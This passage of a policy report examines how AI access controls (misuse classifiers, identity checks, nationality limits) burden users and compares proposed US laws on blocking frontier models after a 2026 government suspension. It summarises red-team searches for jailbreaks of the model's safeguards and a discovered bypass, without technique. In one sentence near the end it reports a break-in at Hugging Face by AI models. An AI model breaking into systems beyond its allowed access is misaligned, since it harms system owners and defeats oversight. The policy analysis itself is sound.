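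- flagged sessions: 1,000,000 × 0.05 = 50,000
- real misuse: 1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 100
- share of flags that fall on other users: 49,900 ÷ 50,000 = 99.8 percent

The one-in-10,000 misuse rate is an assumption, because Anthropic doesn't publish the real one. If one session in 100 were misuse, 80 percent of the flags would still fall on innocent users. A better classifier would help these users mostly by flagging fewer sessions. At the assumed rate, if flags fell by 60 percent, 30,000 fewer sessions would be interrupted, but 99.5 percent of the remaining flags would still fall on innocent users.

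Averages also don't show that blocks affect some users far more than others. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so a biologist would have seen blocks constantly, while a novelist might never have seen one. Anthropic did this knowingly, to avoid delaying the model for everyone else by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company narrowed the filter in August and cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent. Patients could then ask about lab results more easily, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model.

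Programmers had to wait longer for less restrictive filters. The classifier that Anthropic trained to restore access to Fable 5 in July flagged more harmless coding requests, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* noted. With Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic began to let users search for software flaws, which Fable 5's filters had blocked. It said programmers should see about 60 percent fewer interruptions from its hacking filters. Fable 5.1 still passes on requests to write exploits or to test a network by attacking it. The filters can also interrupt office work. In Anthropic's tests, they stopped Fable 5 on some tasks in a benchmark of business workflows.

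Anthropic handled people developing frontier AI models worse than other users. It initially limited how much Fable 5 would help them and did not tell them. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03 percent of traffic. After complaints, it apologised, told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and made the limit visible. The small percentage understates the harm, because a researcher who doesn't know that a filter weakened an answer may blame the model or her own idea.

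Blocking also pushes people towards identity checks. According to OpenAI, when GPT-5.5 flags a security question, the user may see a suggestion to rephrase it and a link to apply for trusted access. A student who wants to understand a well-known flaw can either accept a partial answer or submit a passport to verify their identity.

### Exclusion by nationality or employer

Identity checks and filters at least give people a way to qualify, but people a company excludes because of their citizenship or employer can do very little about it.

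OpenAI ordinarily restricts access by location. It warns that it may block or suspend accounts used outside the countries it supports, so even a German consultant on a business trip to an unsupported country could lose access. In July it also began restricting what Mitchell (2026) called "higher-risk entities and jurisdictions" in *OpenAI imposes passkey rule for high-risk ChatGPT users*. The effect of citizenship is less clear. In *Organization Verification Policy*, a forum user asked whether a Russian passport disqualifies its holder everywhere or only in Russia. A Russian programmer who has lived in Lisbon for ten years would need to know this before building a business on OpenAI's models.

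The June order excluded people by nationality, and after the government partly relaxed it, foreigners' access depended on their employer. Tech Policy Press reports that Lutnick's second letter let listed organisations share Mythos 5 with their foreign employees, so a Canadian engineer at a power company could use the model only if the company was listed. Published accounts of the letter mention employees but not contractors, so a listed bank that outsourced its security testing to foreign specialists would have had to ask whether they were covered.

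Employers of visa holders already face this problem with other technology. In *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk*, Upadhyay (2026) warned in February that export compliance is now part of sponsoring foreign graduates in training and workers on visas such as the H-1B. Buchalter (2026) advises companies to assess their licensing duties by each foreign worker's citizenship. If hosted AI came under the same rules, a manager might find it easiest to keep foreign staff off the best model, which would make them slower at their jobs than American colleagues. No published case shows that an employer did this in June, when nobody had access to Fable 5.

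### Which costs came from governments

Several of these burdens began before Lutnick sent his letter, so the order can't have caused them.

| Burden | When it began | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks at Anthropic | April 2026 | Anthropic's own policy |
| 30-day storage | 9 June | Anthropic's own policy |
| Fallbacks to a weaker model | 9 June | Anthropic's own policy |
| Loss of Fable 5 | 12 June, until 1 July | The order, which Anthropic could meet quickly only by shutting out Americans too |
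| Wait for GPT-5.6 | 26 June, until 9 July | The government's request to OpenAI |
| Mythos 5 and 5.1 for US organisations only | 26 June | Government approval, which came first for Americans |
| More blocks on harmless coding requests | 1 July | Anthropic's effort to get the order lifted |

Government controls left most American users without a new model for some weeks and with a stricter filter for a time, but the lasting burdens on these users come from the companies. Foreign security teams that want Mythos face lasting burdens mainly from the government.

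The line between controls that governments impose and controls that companies choose isn't always clear. Anthropic gives legal obligations as one reason for its identity checks, and a company may tighten its rules because it expects officials to step in otherwise. Some controls also serve commercial interests. Filters against distillation, for example, protect the public from copies without safeguards, but also protect the developer from cheaper competitors. Anthropic would probably have built them even if the US government had taken no interest.

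### Who bears most of the cost, and who gains

Several of these burdens can fall on the same person, such as a security researcher who works alone in Nairobi. Filters block her requests more often than other people's because her job is attacking software. To reduce the blocks at OpenAI, she needs a paid plan, a suitable ID and a hardware key, and Daybreak has to be available in her country. If the check fails, nobody will tell her why. She can't get Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic gave it only to American organisations. A large American bank may have already arranged everything for a researcher who does the same work there.

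Small firms have a similar problem with fixed costs. A specialist needs some days to trace every connection to a model whether the company has 30 employees or 30,000, although the larger company usually has more connections to trace. Small firms also have less influence over AI providers' rules. Anthropic redesigned its storage rule after talking to a quarter of the hundred largest American companies, but a village clinic would probably not get the same attention. Forrester thought the price of Mythos 5 and the need for approval had widened the gap between "haves and have-nots" in cybersecurity.

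Anthropic offers scientists free or discounted subscriptions, but Fable 5.1 passes a subscribing virologist's professional questions to a weaker model. She can apply to a separate programme for life scientists, run by Anthropic in partnership with the US government, but it had only its first participants in September. University laboratories also employ many foreign researchers on visas, so restricting access by nationality would split their teams.

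Some businesses gain from the controls. Persona gets more customers, cloud providers sell more storage, and law firms advise clients on orders that few of them can interpret. Yubico introduced a special two-pack of security keys, though OpenAI accepts other brands. Developers gain when a competitor's model goes offline. Large customers gain if they get a strong model for defence months before smaller competitors do.

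### Whether the burdens are worth bearing

Access controls may also benefit the public by preventing attacks, although people rarely notice attacks that didn't happen. In the blocking example, the filter interrupts 499 other sessions for each case of misuse it catches. If each fallback costs an innocent user one dollar's worth of time, the filter is worthwhile when the average misuse session would have done more than $499 of extra harm without it. A single successful attack on a hospital can cost millions of dollars, so a filter could be worthwhile even if only one in several thousand blocked sessions would have led to such an attack.

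This calculation works only if the filter prevents harm that would otherwise happen. An attacker who gets the same help from another model loses a few minutes, while the 499 other users still get weaker answers. The case for blocking is therefore good for abilities only the newest models have, and poor for routine tasks that older or open models can do. Anthropic's decision in September to start allowing searches for flaws fits this reasoning.

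There is decent evidence that the filters are hard to bypass. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a jailbreak that would work on a wide range of requests, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. One outside tester sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, some disguised with 30 publicly known tricks, and it complied with none. But AISI made progress towards a general bypass in a short trial. None of these tests measures whether the filters lead to fewer attacks.

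Evidence for the other checks is thinner. Anthropic says it has seen substantial attempted misuse, including attacks by people using credentials stolen from business customers. That supports requiring hardware keys and some form of monitoring, but identity checks at sign-up would not stop a thief who takes over a verified account. Identity checks should work better against distillation, which Anthropic says often involves thousands of fake accounts, because each account would need a different person's document. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said how many attackers its identity checks have turned away.

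The government's order is harder to defend by its results. Loveless makes the best case for it in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, arguing that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. If officials believed that foreign attackers could unlock Fable 5 that week, they had reason to accept severe disruption for a short time. But nationality is a poor guide to intent. In the first illustration, a provider would have to exclude 40 million foreigners to stop any dangerous ones among them. A filter also affects far more innocent people than guilty ones, but it at least responds to what a person has asked for.

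## Proposals for a law on access to frontier models

A law could specify when the US government may cut off people's access to a model, what it must prove and how long the cut-off may last. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export law to cut off access in June 2026 because no statute had been written for that purpose. Members of Congress had ideas for such a statute, and Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that they had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September.

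The FRONTIER Act is the leading bill on frontier models. Anthropic circulated a rival draft, and Martijn Rasser proposed a new government agency to review models.

### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the duties increase with the developer's size. Every covered developer must publish a report on a model's risks when it releases the model. A developer that has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years must also hire an independent verifier, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department that judges whether the developer is controlling its risks. The verifier reports at least every six months, and Commerce can order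 an extra assessment at any time.

A developer doesn't need permission to release a model. The government can step in only if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which means a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by helping someone make a weapon (including a cyber weapon), by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or by escaping control. A verifier that finds such a risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

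The Secretary can issue a provisional order of up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement. To continue the restriction, he must make a written finding that sets out the facts and his reasons. A final order lasts 90 days, and he can renew it repeatedly with a new finding each time.

The Secretary can restrict particular people, uses or channels instead of shutting the model down. For example, he could block requests to write attack code and leave the model available for other uses. Each order must state what would end it and describe any fix that would remove the danger.

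The developer can demand a hearing, where the Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order. The developer generally can't go to court until the order is final. A federal court in Washington can then overturn the order if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

Customers get much less under the bill, which requires the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones and doesn't require anyone to notify users. A software supplier could lose access to a model for six weeks and learn why only if the developer chose to explain.

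### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October, Politico published details of Anthropic's confidential draft AI safety bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes the draft's tests for blocking a model, which use the same figures as the FRONTIER Act. The largest difference from the Act is the role of the courts. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the danger was imminent, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

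| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that justifies a block | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Sources of the harm | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes; loss of control | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
| Who tests | Verifiers that Commerce licenses | Evaluators that register with Commerce but need no licence |
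| Warning to Commerce | Within 72 hours of finding an imminent danger | Within 72 hours of completing the assessment |
| Who decides on a block | The Commerce Secretary, with court review later | A court, on the government's evidence |
| State laws | Overrides rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | Overrides some; Anthropic promised to rewrite this part |

Under the FRONTIER Act, a model can go offline before the case for blocking it is argued. Anthropic's draft keeps the model available until the government persuades a judge to block it, so the length and scope of a block would presumably depend on what the government could prove.

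Anthropic said the draft contained "sensible policies" that it had been advocating since June. Safety advocates disliked it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. He is right that the government can act faster now, since Lutnick did so in an afternoon by sending a letter. But that letter relied on a doubtful reading of export law, and a court might have rejected it.

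### Rasser's review agency

Rasser wants Congress to create a permanent agency that examines the security of frontier models, with its own emergency powers and enough money to do the work. It would apply the same process to every developer. When someone reported a flaw, the agency would check the claim and choose a remedy in proportion to the danger. Rasser is arguing for an institution, so his essay has less detail on deadlines and standards of proof than a bill would.

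He also wants the agency to work towards mutual recognition of test results with allies. For instance, if Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested a model, American officials could accept its results instead of repeating the tests. That might shorten delays for customers in both countries. Mutual recognition would not oblige the United States to let British customers use the model. The FRONTIER Act has no comparable provision for mutual recognition.

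### June 2026 under the FRONTIER Act

Suppose the FRONTIER Act had been fully in force when Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that Fable 5 was above the computing threshold. The deadlines below come from the bill as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives.

1. **Thursday 11 June.** Amazon tells Anthropic and the White House about the bypass. Anthropic has no duty to report it within 72 hours, because that duty covers events such as stolen weights and loss of control, and a jailbreak alone is neither. But Commerce can order Anthropic's verifier to examine the finding.
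2. **Friday 12 June.** Lutnick judges that the danger is imminent and catastrophic. He must give Anthropic notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why there is no time. He then issues a provisional order that states its basis.
3. **Saturday 13 June.** Anthropic asks for a hearing and also asks Lutnick to lift the order. He must answer the second request by 27 June and decide the hearing by 13 July.
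4. **Monday 20 July.** If Lutnick took until 13 July, the provisional order expires a week later. A final order issued that day could keep the restrictions in place until 18 October.

The actual suspension lasted 18 days, so a provisional order could have covered all of it, and Fable 5 might not have come back any sooner. The bill also sets no minimum notice period, so the 90 minutes' notice that Anthropic says it received might have been enough.

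Under the bill, Anthropic would have received a statement of the government's reasons, access to the evidence and a description of the fix officials wanted. Its customers would have benefited if Lutnick had chosen a narrow order, such as one restricting only Fable 5's security work. An accountant in Ohio and a translator in Nairobi would then both have kept the model. But the bill would also have let him suspend it for everyone. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued in June, would have had no right to a hearing, and courts could have reviewed the provisional order only on a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional.

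It is less clear whether the bypass met the legal test. Anthropic's main argument was that GPT-5.5 and other models could find the same flaws. The bill disregards information that people can get elsewhere, but only from "a source other than a foundation model", so GPT-5.5's answers wouldn't count. However, the clause on weapons covers only help that is "not publicly available", and anyone could pay to use GPT-5.5. Congress would need to settle whether help available from other models counts as publicly available before passing the bill, because the same argument will come up in almost every dispute about a jailbreak. On the public evidence, Lutnick could perhaps have defended a provisional order but would have struggled to justify a final one.

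Lutnick might also have avoided the new law. The bill makes emergency orders the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. His letter gave a different reason, that foreign military-intelligence services might obtain the models. He could send the same letter again and say it had nothing to do with catastrophe. Anthropic could sue immediately, but a judge would first have to determine the government's real motive.

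### June 2026 under Anthropic's draft

Under Anthropic's draft, Lutnick would have had to go to court on 12 June with evidence that the bypass could lead to an attack causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The government has published no such evidence. Unless the NSA's secret assessment was much stronger than anything made public, Fable 5 would probably have stayed online while Anthropic improved its safeguards. Subscribers would have kept their access, and Anthropic's foreign staff could have helped improve the safeguards.

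If officials were right about the bypass, the draft could have given attackers time to use it while lawyers prepared court papers, although judges can act within hours in an emergency. The draft would also have weakened the government's bargaining position, because Anthropic would have had less reason to promise officials early access to future models if Fable 5 had stayed online.

Programmers might have ended up with the stricter safety classifier whether or not the government required it. Lutnick could have named it as the required fix under the FRONTIER Act. Even without that requirement, Anthropic might have built it to stop Amazon's technique.

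### Whether large companies would capture the system

Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their own evaluators, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. But an evaluator that wants to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient.

The FRONTIER Act has a milder form of the same problem, since the developer still picks its verifier. But Commerce must confirm that a verifier is independent of the industry before licensing it, and must revoke the licence if models the verifier has approved turn out to be badly controlled. The verifier also sends each report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't quietly ask for changes first. However, the bill protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes one reason for them to be careful.

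The FRONTIER Act reserves its most expensive duties for the biggest companies, so it largely avoids protecting incumbents, which start-ups often fear such rules will do. A press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office describes the bill as a targeted approach that doesn't regulate every developer the same way.

Rasser responds to critics who expect industry to capture his proposed agency by saying that capture already happened in June, when officials acted on companies' claims without checking them. That is a good argument for having a reviewer, but it doesn't show that a new agency would stay independent for long. The agency would need engineers who understand frontier models, and most of them work for the companies it would review or might want to later.

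### Political decisions

The FRONTIER Act would leave the main decision with the Commerce Secretary, the official who sent the June letter. He would have to consult a new under secretary for AI security, but he would appoint that person and could ignore the advice. He would also decide the developer's hearing himself or choose the officer who ran it. An administration that wanted to punish a company could therefore keep its model offline for more than a month before a judge reviewed the reasons.

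Supporters can reply that someone has to act quickly in an emergency and that an elected president should answer for the decision. The Secretary would also have to send Congress a copy of each order within three days, which is more than Congress received in June. But the bill gives the Secretary a reason not to publish methods for technical assessments, because he must prepare an assessment before making a formal finding only if he has published such methods. Congress could fix this by requiring an assessment for every final order.

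Anthropic's draft gives better protection against political abuse because a judge decides before anyone loses the model. But judges know little about hacking and would depend on experts from the two sides. Rasser's agency could supply a neutral opinion, so his proposal and a court requirement would work well together.

### Standards that may be too weak

When Obernolte and Trahan released an earlier draft in June, a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill is open to a similar objection.

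The bill's $1 billion damage threshold suits a biological weapon better than ordinary cybercrime. If a jailbreak helped 5,000 criminals steal $300,000 each, the total loss would be $1.5 billion, but the Secretary might have no power to act because no single incident would come near $1 billion. The bill also lets Commerce raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so if developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power than the threshold, the law will not cover those models.

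A high threshold also protects users, because officials could not easily shut down a popular model over a minor flaw, as they probably did in June. The FRONTIER Act applies the same test to full suspensions and to narrow restrictions, such as blocking a single dangerous use. A better compromise might be to keep the high threshold for full suspensions and set a lower one for narrow restrictions.

States could do little to fill the gap. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws that the bill is meant to displace. The June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, whereas the July bill sets no end date. It still lets state attorneys general receive developers' reports and sue for penalties, and it leaves states free to protect children and regulate businesses that use AI. Trahan defends the bill as a single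 national standard, which would spare developers from filing different reports in each state. But a state couldn't respond if that standard proved too weak.

### Delay to defenders

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers could release models as soon as they published their reports, so a hospital's software supplier would not have to wait for a government review. An emergency order might still take away a tool the supplier needed, but the Secretary could exempt defenders, as Lutnick eventually did for selected American users of Mythos 5.

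The opposite complaint is that the bill does not guarantee defenders a head start. A developer could release a model with strong hacking abilities to the public, making it available to banks and criminals on the same day. It could instead release the model confidentially to defenders first, and the bill would let it postpone the public report while it did so, but a company racing a competitor may not want to wait.

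### No federal power, or a licence for every model

Some people would reject all these proposals because they oppose giving the government any power over releases. Anyone who agrees with TechFreedom that the First Amendment protects AI has reason to see even a 45-day order as censorship before publication. A practical objection is that a power meant for emergencies tends to grow, and that companies will hold models back to avoid provoking officials.

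If Congress does nothing, officials can keep using the export-control letters and informal requests they used in June. Opponents of federal control would do better to ask Congress to ban those methods. The FRONTIER Act's clause forbidding other routes partly bans them, and Congress could in principle pass a stronger ban without creating the emergency power.

Mandatory licensing would go much further in the other direction by requiring a developer to show that its model was safe enough before anyone could use it. The case for licensing is strongest for open-weight models, because an emergency order would come too late to recall published copies. For hosted models, which a provider can switch off, licensing would delay every release to prevent harm from a few. The FRONTIER Act requires large developers to register and pay a fee before they develop or operate a frontier model, but it gives Commerce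 no stated power to refuse a registration over safety.

A few people want more than licensing. Froman mentions Andrea Miotti's proposal for an international treaty that would ban superintelligence, and calls it "rather draconian". Such a treaty would remove the need for release rules for the most advanced systems, because nobody could lawfully build them, but countries would still need rules for the models they already have.

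### Where the proposals stood in early December 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models gave the FRONTIER Act some momentum. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pressing for a committee session in September to amend the bill with rules on containing models. Lawmakers were becoming more willing to regulate AI, but McDaniel (2026) warned in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that regulation might take time. House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

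LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with a second referral to the science committee. Congress had not enacted it by early December. There is no public sign that any member has introduced Anthropic's draft, and Rasser's agency remains a proposal. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act will probably have to reintroduce it.
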